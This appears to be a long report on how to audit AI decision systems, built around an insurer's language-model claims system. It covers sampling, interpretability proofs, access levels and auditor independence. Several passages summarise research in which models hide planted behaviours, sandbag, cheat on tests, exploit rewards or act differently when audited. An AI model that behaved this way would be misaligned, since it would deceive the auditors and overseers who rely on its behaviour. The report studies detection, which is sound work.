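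Later events are useful for checking predictions of things the insurer will eventually observe, such as the cost of a treatment, but less useful for checking refusals. Suppose the system refuses 15,000 claims, 600 customers appeal, and 240 of them win. An auditor can't apply the 40% success rate to the other 14,400 refusals, because customers with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while the sickest may be unable to. If a patient never gets the refused scan, perhaps nobody will ever learn what it would have shown. Back-testing has the same gap, whereas an insurer can eventually compare the chain-ladder method's forecasts with every payment.

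Testing how the system reached its decisions is the hardest of the three approaches to apply. An actuary can dispute the reserve's assumption that claims grow by 10% in their third year, because it is a statement about the world. The AUASB counts information derived from data as an assumption if the technique that produced it lacks a well-established theoretical basis. Read literally, that could make every parameter of a language model an assumption, and no one can judge whether an individual parameter is reasonable. The auditor can still examine the parts that people wrote or chose, such as the instructions, the policy documents and any threshold for sending a case to a human.

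The auditor can apply data checks in full to the inputs, for example by confirming that the system received every page of the letter and the right version of the policy. The auditor can't check the training data as fully, because the supplier usually holds them and there is no equivalent of a bank statement to compare them with. It is also unclear what "complete" would mean for a collection of text from the internet.

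Replication carries over only in part. EU insurers must test the stability of their capital models, and rerunning a language model on the same letters tests its stability too, but not whether it is correct. A second actuary can rebuild a pension valuation from its specification, but no written specification determines how a language model will treat each letter, and training a second model on the same data would generally produce somewhat different behaviour. The auditor can still replicate the insurer's evaluation. If the insurer reports a breach rate of 1.5%, the auditor can draw the test cases again, have other assessors judge them and recompute the rate.

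Sensitivity tests work well on the inputs. Suppose the auditor takes 200 letters that mention "chest pain", changes the phrase to "tightness in the chest" in a copy of each, and finds that the decision changes in 12 pairs. If the wording makes no difference under the policy, one decision in each of those pairs must be wrong. The auditor has then shown that at least 12 of the 400 decisions, or 3%, are wrong, without having to decide any of the claims. Some changes may come from random variation, which the auditor can measure by running the original letters twice. The 3% is not an estimate for Claim A, because the auditor chose the letters. The test also can't detect pairs in which both decisions are wrong.

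Auditors can also use attribution to explain a change in a model's results. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 15% to 18% in a year when the insurer also installed a new version of the model. The auditor runs the old version on this year's claims and gets a refusal rate of 16%. One percentage point of the rise comes from the different claims, and two come from the new version. Running the new version on last year's claims might give a slightly different split, so the auditor should try both. The auditor can only run the old version if it is still available. An insurer that rents its model from a supplier may lose access to old versions, so it should at least keep each version's decisions on a fixed set of claims.

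A supplier may also withhold the code and training data. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this problem, but still expects banks to understand the design of the models they buy and monitor the results. The FDIC, another bank regulator, has suggested that a bank could require evidence of how the supplier built the model, the supplier's test results and a list of known limitations, and then do its own sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. An insurer buying a language model could ask for the same things, although the supplier will seldom have tested the model on anything like the insurer's letters.

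Conceptual soundness carries over least. An actuary knows in advance that the chain-ladder method will fail if the insurer starts paying claims faster, because the method's assumptions imply it. Nobody has a comparable theory of when a language model will misread a letter. The 2026 bank guidance suggests that, for some models, evaluating their theory may be less practical than comparing them with other models or using interpretability measures, which are attempts to explain a model's outputs from its inputs or internals. Comparison helps less where, as noted earlier, both models are more likely to misread the same letters. Testing more decisions can largely make up for the missing theory for Claim A, but not for Claim B.

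## How well the auditor must understand the system

An auditor may know a lot about the claims system without knowing how the language model turns a particular letter into a refusal. Whether that gap matters depends on the claim being audited and on which kind of knowledge the auditor lacks, because "understanding" covers at least four kinds.

### Four kinds of understanding

Understanding the purpose means knowing what the system is for, who relies on it and what counts as a failure. The insurer built the claims system to apply the policy terms, not to choose the best treatment, so the system is working correctly when it rejects a claim for an effective treatment that the policy excludes.

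Understanding the system's behaviour means knowing how its outputs respond to its inputs. Someone who knows that the system refuses 15% of claims, and that rewording "chest pain" changes 6% of decisions, understands some of its behaviour. They may have learned both facts through black-box access alone.

Understanding the dependencies means knowing which parts and assumptions the result relies on. Here they include the scanner, the supplier's model, the insurer's instructions, the policy documents and the rule that sends some refusals to a nurse. An auditor who knows them can say which changes would invalidate last year's test results.

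Understanding the mechanism means knowing why the system should behave the same way on cases nobody has tried. Actuaries know this for the chain-ladder method, but nobody knows it for a large language model.

A system can behave well for a bad reason. If the claims system approves urgent claims mainly because they arrive on hospital letterhead, it will pass every test on last year's letters but fail when a hospital switches to plain email. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) uses the term "mechanistic anomaly" for an input that a network handles well, but for a different reason than the one behind its usual good performance. An example would be an urgent claim sent by email that the system approves only because the treatment is cheap. An auditor who checks only the decisions would count that approval as a success.

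### What professional rules require

Financial auditors must understand a company well enough to see where a material error could arise. ISA 315, the international standard on assessing the risk of misstatement, requires them to understand the business and its surroundings, the accounting rules it follows and its internal controls, including the computer systems behind the accounts. The IAASB, which issues the standard, accepts that auditors will know less about the company than its managers do.

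For the claims system, this covers the purpose and most of the dependencies. But the comparison with managers holds only if managers understand their own business. The insurer's managers can explain the appeals process better than any auditor, yet neither they nor the supplier can fully explain why the model refused a particular letter.

Under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, American actuaries who use a model built by others, and who can't learn much about it or can't understand its workings, should disclose how far they relied on it. They should also make a reasonable attempt to understand its intended purpose, general operation, major sensitivities and dependencies, and key strengths and limitations. An actuary could do most of this for a rented language model, but its limitations are difficult to list without some idea of why it works. Disclosing the reliance is honest, but the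 reader still bears the risk of relying on a model the actuary doesn't fully understand.

Under the EU's Solvency II rules, an insurer that calculates its capital with its own model must pass a "use test" by showing that the model plays an important part in running the business, for example in managing risk and allocating capital. Its directors must also be able to show an overall understanding of the model, including its limitations. The idea is that people who depend on a model for their own decisions will notice its faults. This works less well for the claims system. Although the insurer uses it every day, wrongful refusals save the insurer money in the short run, so managers have little reason to look for them.

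The EU's AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much those people must understand.

### How many questions the auditor must ask

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a black-box audit by its query complexity, the number of inputs the auditor must submit to reach a conclusion. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies whether explanations can reduce that number. Its auditor tests whether one feature, such as the patient's age, affects a program's decisions. The auditor must detect an effect with high probability if age matters in more than a chosen share of cases, and must never report one if age never matters.

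Without explanations, the auditor can test for the effect of age by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in age. If age changes the decision in 1% of pairs, a random sample of 299 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one where it does. If age changes the decision in only 1 pair in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 pairs for the same chance, the same number as for Claim B.

Now suppose that the program is a simple formula that scores each claim as

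3 × severity − 4 × cost + 0 × age

and approves it if the score is above zero. A claim with severity 1 and cost 2 scores −5, so the program refuses it. The auditor asks for a counterfactual explanation, the most similar claim that would have got the opposite decision. That claim lies just past severity 1.6 and cost 1.2, with the same age. The changes of +0.6 and −0.8 are in the same proportion as the weights of 3 and −4, and age has not changed, so its weight must be zero. One query has settled the question for every possible claim.

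The auditor can generalise from one claim only because they already know that the program adds up weighted features. Yadav and colleagues found that other explanations help less. An "anchor" describes a range of similar cases that would get the same decision. In the worst case it is no more useful than the decision itself, though in experiments typical anchors considerably reduced the number of queries. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, and the explanation is the path it followed. With this kind of explanation, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the size of the tree.

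The same paper defines a property as testable if any two systems that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. Claims A and B are testable in this sense because they concern only the decisions. An auditor could therefore settle both using only queries, given enough of them. A claim that the insurer designed the system without regard to cost is not testable, since two systems with identical behaviour can have different design histories.

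All of this assumes that the explanations are truthful. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a company that might invent them. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that supposedly matches the system's decisions in a small region of similar cases. To check the rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. If the region contains only one case in a million, an auditor with 100,000 cases has a 90% chance of finding no other case to check the rule against.

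Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that checking whether the reasons given for a model's decisions are real can take a very large number of queries, and they point out that the regions where each explanation applies often shrink exponentially as the number of features grows. An insurer could attach a plausible reason to every refusal, and an auditor who saw only the refusals and reasons might never be able to tell whether the reasons were real. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the auditor would need more access to the model.

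A system may also answer differently during an audit than it does outside one. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that for models flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing queries guards against this better than random sampling.

### Turning understanding into proof

An auditor who understands a mechanism should be able to predict its behaviour on cases they haven't tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a mathematical test. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's parameters to work out the procedure it follows.

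Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, such lists, so a computer can try them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the lists. Trying every list proves that figure without any understanding of how the networks work, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length, reaching about 280 trillion for lists of eight numbers.

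The researchers then worked out that a network gives each number in the list a weight, about 3.4 times the weight it would give a number smaller by one. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Even in a list such as 40, 39, 39, 39, which is harder than most, the 40 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the total weight, more than the three 39s combined.

This knowledge shortens the proof, because the auditor can check a few difficult lists and infer that the network handles the easier ones too. For example, if a network is right on certain simple lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related lists with four. The table compares proofs that use different amounts of understanding.

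| What the proof uses | Operations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it tries every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network divides into three separate paths | 34 million | 95% |
| How the network weights and copies numbers | 2 million | 70% |
| The same, but without a shortcut for parts that hardly vary | 2 million | 35% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the accuracy that each proof guarantees differs. Understanding the networks reduced the work by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 5 percentage points. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same work, but the one that uses more knowledge guarantees twice the accuracy.

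Understanding a network can also show where it is likely to fail. Gross and colleagues found that the copying is reliable only for numbers above about 6. This weakness therefore matters only when all four numbers are very small, which happens in about 1 list in 7,000. An auditor who tested 300 random lists would have a 96% chance of drawing no such list. Someone who had studied the mechanism would know which lists to try. An auditor of Claim B similarly needs to know which kinds of doctors' letters are likely to cause failures.

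The main obstacle to a proof is the part of the network that nobody can explain, because the proof must allow for all the small unexplained errors combining in the worst possible way. Accountants face the same problem with rounding. If a clerk rounds 10,000 invoices to the nearest dollar, the total is typically wrong by about $29, but the only certain limit is $5,000. In a network, such errors pass through one component after another, and the guarantee can quickly become worthless even though the network works well.

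Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks, but neither led to a useful guarantee. With a more complete explanation, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the check ran three times faster than trying every input.

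The failure of the earlier explanations is a warning to auditors, because experts had found both convincing enough to publish. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program, called a verifier, that takes the network and an explanation and returns a minimum accuracy. A properly built verifier never returns too high a figure, even if the explanation is wrong, because it checks the explanation against the network's actual parameters. This would suit an audit well, because a developer could supply the explanation and the auditor wouldn't have to trust it.

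### From toy networks to language models

These networks are tiny, and the tasks have exact answers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which offers similar guarantees for parts of networks, says that verification techniques are still limited for state-of-the-art models but are improving quickly.

To interpret a larger model, researchers often train a second, simpler network to stand in for part of it. The stand-in represents each input as a short list of features with readable labels, such as "legal language" or "medical emergency". An auditor could use the labels to get an idea of what the model is doing, but only if the stand-in is faithful to the model.

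In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how rewording a sentence changes its 20 strongest features, using nine stand-ins for five small open models. In the worst case, a stand-in for GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 in place in the most affected layer, and a full paraphrase left about 2. The best stand-in kept 16 or 17 after a one-word change. In one example, the labels changed from growing a pathogen to workplace culture, although the sentence still meant the same thing.

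Some of this instability comes from the model. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word after 21% of the one-word changes, and a faithful stand-in should reflect that. Training the stand-in with verification in mind made the provable gap between it and the model about 90% smaller, but only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were then certain to survive rewording. For now, an auditor should treat a feature label as a lead, not as evidence of how the system will treat the next letter.

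Another approach aims for a good estimate instead of certainty. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They describe the spread of possible inputs mathematically and work out how each layer transforms it. On networks with four hidden layers, this method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

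That would suit an auditor of Claim B. But the networks in these tests had random parameters and had mostly learned nothing. Their inputs also followed a simple mathematical distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for doctors' letters.

### Experiments with hidden behaviours

Auditing games test more directly whether access and understanding help. One team trains a model to behave badly in some way, and another team tries to find out what the first one did. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Three of four human teams discovered that a language model had a hidden objective of exploiting the way its training rewarded it. This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much of the success came from the tools and how much from the people.

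Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when questioned. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

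With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tool was a black-box one that had the model continue a piece of text instead of answering a question. When a second AI model wrote a varied set of openings for this tool, success rose to 58%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the tool made no difference, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never used it.

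The white-box tools did worse. They raised success from 40% to 47% on the easiest models to audit, but on the models with the strongest training against confession they made the agent slightly less successful than it was with chat alone. One tool, which shifts a model's internal activity towards honesty, cut overall success to 22%. It often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

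White-box tools did help in some cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that lists the model's active features. Those features were related to government and regulation, so the agent asked about these topics until the bias showed. However, with two of the black-box tools, the agent found the same model's bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

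The agent also failed to use some of the evidence from inside the model. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool displayed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger agent or a human expert might do better, so the results partly measure the skill of one small model.

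Every model in AuditBench concealed something, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that conceals nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. Human auditors examined five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities in tests. After 160 hours of work with black-box tools and some access to the internals, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that concealed abilities and wrongly flagging the other three. When they were also allowed to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still fewer than random guessing would average.

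Taylor and colleagues found the tools that read the model's internal activity more promising than the black-box ones, but those tools also raised false alarms, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them. The opposing team deliberately made the game hard by training the models to mislead the auditors. The game involved only a few models and one team of auditors, so its results don't give a reliable detection rate.

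*Pando* (2026) points out that a white-box tool may seem useful only because the auditor asked better questions while using it. When the comparison was fair and the models explained their decisions faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. Black-box audits succeeded more often when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. An auditor of the claims system should therefore read any reasoning the system writes down, but if no bias is mentioned there, that is weak evidence that the system has none.

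*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that current tools for reading a model's internals give AI auditors no clear gains. That could change quickly. All these experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise by themselves.

The games also differ from most audits in that the auditor has to discover what is wrong with the model. An auditor of Claim A or Claim B already knows which failure to look for and has to measure how often it happens, and a tool that is good at suggesting what might be wrong may be useless for that.

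### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. No set of queries can cover all possible inputs, so the result depends on the auditor's guesses about which ones matter. White-box access allows more powerful automated searches for failures, examination of the internals, and further training to bring out dormant abilities. It also lets the auditor test a system's parts separately, whereas someone who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model is good or a filter is hiding its failures. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents, training data and the developer's own test results, which would help them design better tests.

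Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. Training data and code may suggest problems, but the same data and code can produce models that behave quite differently. Querying the finished model shows what that particular model does. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to being able to inspect every component as well. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model, so an auditor can repeat them after an update, and the company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

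The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur agree that queries are not always enough, because they can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. One of their examples is Facebook's ranking program, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the program's objectives could have questioned the factor of five straight away, but would still have needed to look at the posts to find out what harm it did.

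People who think an auditor only needs to examine a system's behaviour often point to medicine. Regulators approve drugs because they work in clinical trials, even when nobody fully knows how. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Proponents argue that policyholders can rely on a language model that passes its tests, just as patients rely on lithium.

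The comparison works well for common failures. But if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the rule of three shows only that the side effect occurs in at most about 1 patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep watching for rare harms after approval, and sometimes withdraw a drug. The insurer's supplier may also replace the model every few months, whereas a drug remains the same molecule. So the medical precedent supports testing Claim A by its results, but it supports Claim B only if the insurer freezes the system and accepts that some patients may be harmed before anyone knows how common the harm is.

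On the present evidence, auditors should judge whether a claim is true by the system's behaviour, and use access to the internals to choose what to test. This fits the auditing games, where the agent that listed a model's features still had to confirm its suspicion by asking questions. Casper and colleagues are right that auditors should state what access they had, because readers will otherwise assume that they looked everywhere.

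### Auditing the developers' understanding

An auditor can also test whether the people who built a system understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that develop frontier AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues worry that people will approve work they no longer understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had risen while human reviewers made fewer comments per line.

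In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of a company's work, such as a change to how it trains its models. The people responsible explain the work in a meeting, without using AI to produce their answers. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer the auditor's questions. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until somebody understands it.

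The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process they followed, and a good familiarity with their findings and test results. Bodkin and colleagues require only the understanding that prevails in the industry of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour.

This exemption is realistic, since every team would fail without it. But a team could then pass with full marks and have no idea why their model misreads a letter about a stroke. Nuclear operators must also pass examinations, but the physics of a reactor is well understood. A comprehension audit establishes that the developers know the purpose and dependencies of what they did, but it does not make the model's mechanism any clearer.

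The sampling works the same way as for claims decisions. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest choosing some projects by warning signs instead, such as a large change with hardly any review comments. Nobody has tried the scheme on a large scale, and employees may learn to prepare good answers. Even so, an insurer's auditor could use the idea with little effort by asking the engineer who last reworded the system's instructions what each sentence is for.

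### What Claims A and B require

The two claims need different amounts of each kind of understanding.

| Understanding of | Claim A: at most 2% of decisions breach the policy terms | Claim B: fewer than 1 decision in 100,000 wrongly refuses urgent treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Needed to define a breach | Needed to define urgent treatment and a wrongful refusal |
| Behaviour | A random sample is enough | Far too many cases for an ordinary sample |
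| Dependencies | Needed to know which changes make the result out of date | Needed to find failures that the controls would also miss |
| Mechanism | Not needed for decisions already made | Needed, unless a very large test or a simpler safeguard can replace it |

The auditor can test Claim A without knowing how the language model works. The 149 decisions represent the year's 100,000 because the auditor drew them at random. They wouldn't be enough to support a claim by the insurer that the system will do equally well next year, because the auditor can't sample letters that doctors haven't written yet.

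For Claim B, the insurer can reduce how much the auditor must understand about the model by adding a simple safeguard, such as a fixed rule that sends every refusal to a doctor before the customer hears of it. Reviewing 15,000 refusals a year at 15 minutes each would take about two full-time doctors. The auditor can read the few lines of code that contain the rule and confirm from the logs that no refusal bypassed it.

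The auditor can then test the system and the doctors separately. About 15,000 error-free decisions would show that the system by itself wrongly refuses urgent treatment at most once in 5,000 decisions. Only the roughly 2,250 refusals among them need checking, which would take one assessor about four months. If the doctors also catch all 59 wrongful refusals that the auditor plants among their cases, they probably miss at most 5%. Multiplying the two limits gives at most 1 wrongful refusal that the doctors miss in 100,000 decisions. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the auditor can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

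This replaces 300,000 decisions with about 15,000, but only if the doctors are as good at catching the system's own mistakes as the planted ones. The system may well make its mistakes on letters that doctors also find hard. If the doctors miss 20% of those mistakes, the limit rises to 1 in 25,000, four times what Claim B allows. To plant the right letters, the auditor has to know what kind of letter the system misreads, which still requires some understanding of the mechanism.

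## Access, outside experts and independence

The insurer supplies most of the evidence on the claims system, including the decision log, the doctors' letters and the records of who reviewed each refusal, so the auditor has to judge how far to trust it. The insurer probably also chose the auditor and pays the fee, which readers have to take into account when deciding how far to trust the auditor.

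### Evidence that the audited party produced

Under AS 1105, an auditor who relies on a company's information must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that it is. To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries in the decision log and compares them with the letters that customers received. To test completeness, as described earlier, the auditor starts with the incoming forms and checks that they appear in the log. The information must also be detailed enough for its purpose. If a log records every refusal correctly but not which version of the system made it, the auditor can't use it to tell whether the latest version is worse than earlier ones.

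These tests don't work if someone at the insurer has altered the log and the letters so that they match. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by how much tampering an auditor could detect.

| Evidence | Tampering the auditor could detect |
|---|---|
| The AI system's own account of what it did | None |
| Ordinary logs that the operator or supplier keeps | Changes by the AI system itself |
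| Signed records whose fingerprints an outsider holds | Later changes by the operator or supplier as well |
| Records from protected hardware that vouches for the program it ran | Records that the supplier invented from the start as well |

The insurer's log belongs in the second row, because an engineer with the right password could rewrite it. The insurer could come close to the third row by sending the auditor a digital fingerprint of the log every night. This would expose later changes, but the insurer could still record a false entry before sending that day's fingerprint. Even protected hardware shows only which program ran, and the auditor has to trust the hardware's maker.

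A genuine record may also cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that fingerprints pages at 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its program might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases the program had stopped exactly at its size limit. Each fingerprint was correct for the part the program had read. Similarly, if the insurer's scanner stopped after ten pages, it would leave a genuine record of only part of a 14-page letter. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the company excluded and why.

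Whole systems can be missing from the evidence too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may find a developer's main product well controlled and never see an internal version with wider permissions. An insurer could likewise offer its main claims system for audit and not mention a second system that handles claims above $50,000.

To detect such omissions, they suggest that auditors sample logs at random, compare public documents with internal ones, and give employees a protected way to report what is missing. For AI developers, they add compute accounting, in which the company accounts for its use of computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the figures. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, just as an auditor would treat a decision with a missing letter as an error.

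Asking for more documents doesn't always help. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo considers a million documents as useless to an auditor as none, and thinks auditors mainly need access to people. His view is too strong for Claim A, which an auditor can largely settle from records. But an engineer can quickly tell the auditor which documents matter, or that nobody wrote the important one.

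The model's answers are also evidence from the audited party. Krywko describes experiments from August 2026 in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor would still be wise to send test claims from an ordinary customer account.

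### Relying on a specialist

Few people can judge a doctor's letter, an insurance policy and a language model equally well, so the auditor will need help from experts. ISA 620, the international standard on using an expert's work, requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expert is competent, capable and objective. The auditor must also understand the expert's field well enough to define the task and judge the result. The auditor then checks whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with the other evidence, and examines any important assumptions, methods and source data.

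The PCAOB's AS 1210 sets similar rules for outside specialists whom an auditor hires. If a specialist has ties to the audited company that could affect their judgment, the auditor must test their work more thoroughly or find another specialist.

Under ISA 620, the auditor alone is responsible for the opinion and normally may not mention the expert in a clean report. The auditor therefore can't excuse a wrong opinion by saying that the expert seemed competent.

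An insurance audit often involves two actuaries, one who calculated the reserve for the insurer and one who checks it for the auditor. Suppose the auditor's actuary reports that the $97 million reserve described earlier is reasonable. An auditor who couldn't have calculated the reserve can still ask how much data supports each growth factor and how far the reserve moves if a factor changes. The answers for the doubtful factor in that example should worry even a non-specialist. But an auditor who has never heard of growth factors wouldn't know to ask. To challenge a specialist, the auditor needs to know enough to find the assumption on which the specialist's conclusion depends, which is much less than the specialist knows.

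When a specialist examines the claims system with an interpretability tool and reports that the patient's age doesn't affect its decisions, the auditor should ask how often the tool finds such an effect when somebody has deliberately planted one, and how often it reports one that isn't there. If the specialist has no figures, the auditor can prepare a few systems with known biases and test the specialist on them.

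Such tests matter more for AI specialists than for actuaries, who have professional examinations, written standards and disciplinary bodies. Krywko reports that no standard defines a rigorous AI audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that technical evaluators understand models while assurance firms understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

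Chiodo goes further and argues that an audit team needs an expert in every role on the development team. That seems necessary only if the auditor is examining the whole development process. For Claim A, two people who can read a policy and a doctor's letter are more useful than an expert in training neural networks.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Even an audit firm with excellent specialists can see only what the company shows it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to indicate how much an auditor of a frontier AI developer saw and how much the auditor took on trust.

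| Level and duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that departs from the documents; deliberate concealment | Already |
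| AAL-2, months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; failure to follow policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or several colluding parties | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
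| AAL-4, continuous | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. The dates it gives for those two highest levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though their jobs also give them relevant experience.

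Without the levels, readers would have to guess whether an auditor spent three weeks sending queries or three years inside the company. But the levels mainly measure how little the auditor had to trust the company, not how well the evidence supports a particular claim. For example, an auditor with little more than AAL-1 access could support Claim A with 149 randomly drawn decisions, if the list of decisions was complete. An auditor with AAL-3 access would still lack the 300,000 error-free decisions needed to support Claim B by sampling.

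Independence requirements also rise with the level. AAL-1 requires standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods between jobs at audit firms and AI companies, and requires auditors not to depend on a single client. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

### What happens when the audited firm pays

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether it matters who pays the auditor. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. As safeguards, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, significantly less than it cost to take all the measurements,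 so auditors were presumably inventing some of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
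- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low reading. The new system cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

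Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from the new system attracting more honest people. This is a reason to be sceptical of proposals that rely mainly on finding auditors of good character.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. But Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy in the second year helped by itself. Random rechecks are probably important, since if an auditor falsifies ten readings, there is an 89% chance that the technicians will recheck at least one of them.

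A three-month AI audit would be harder for a second team to repeat than a smoke measurement. But a regulator could easily have other assessors judge 20% of the claims decisions that an auditor had marked as sound.

Financial auditing has stricter oversight than Gujarat's old system, but companies still pay their auditors, and inspectors still find many faults. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. Long experience and detailed standards therefore don't guarantee a sound audit. The figure doesn't mean that 39% of the accounts were wrong, however, and the PCAOB chooses many of the audits because they look risky.

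According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the FRC reviewed the automated tools used by the six largest British audit firms and found that none of the firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality.

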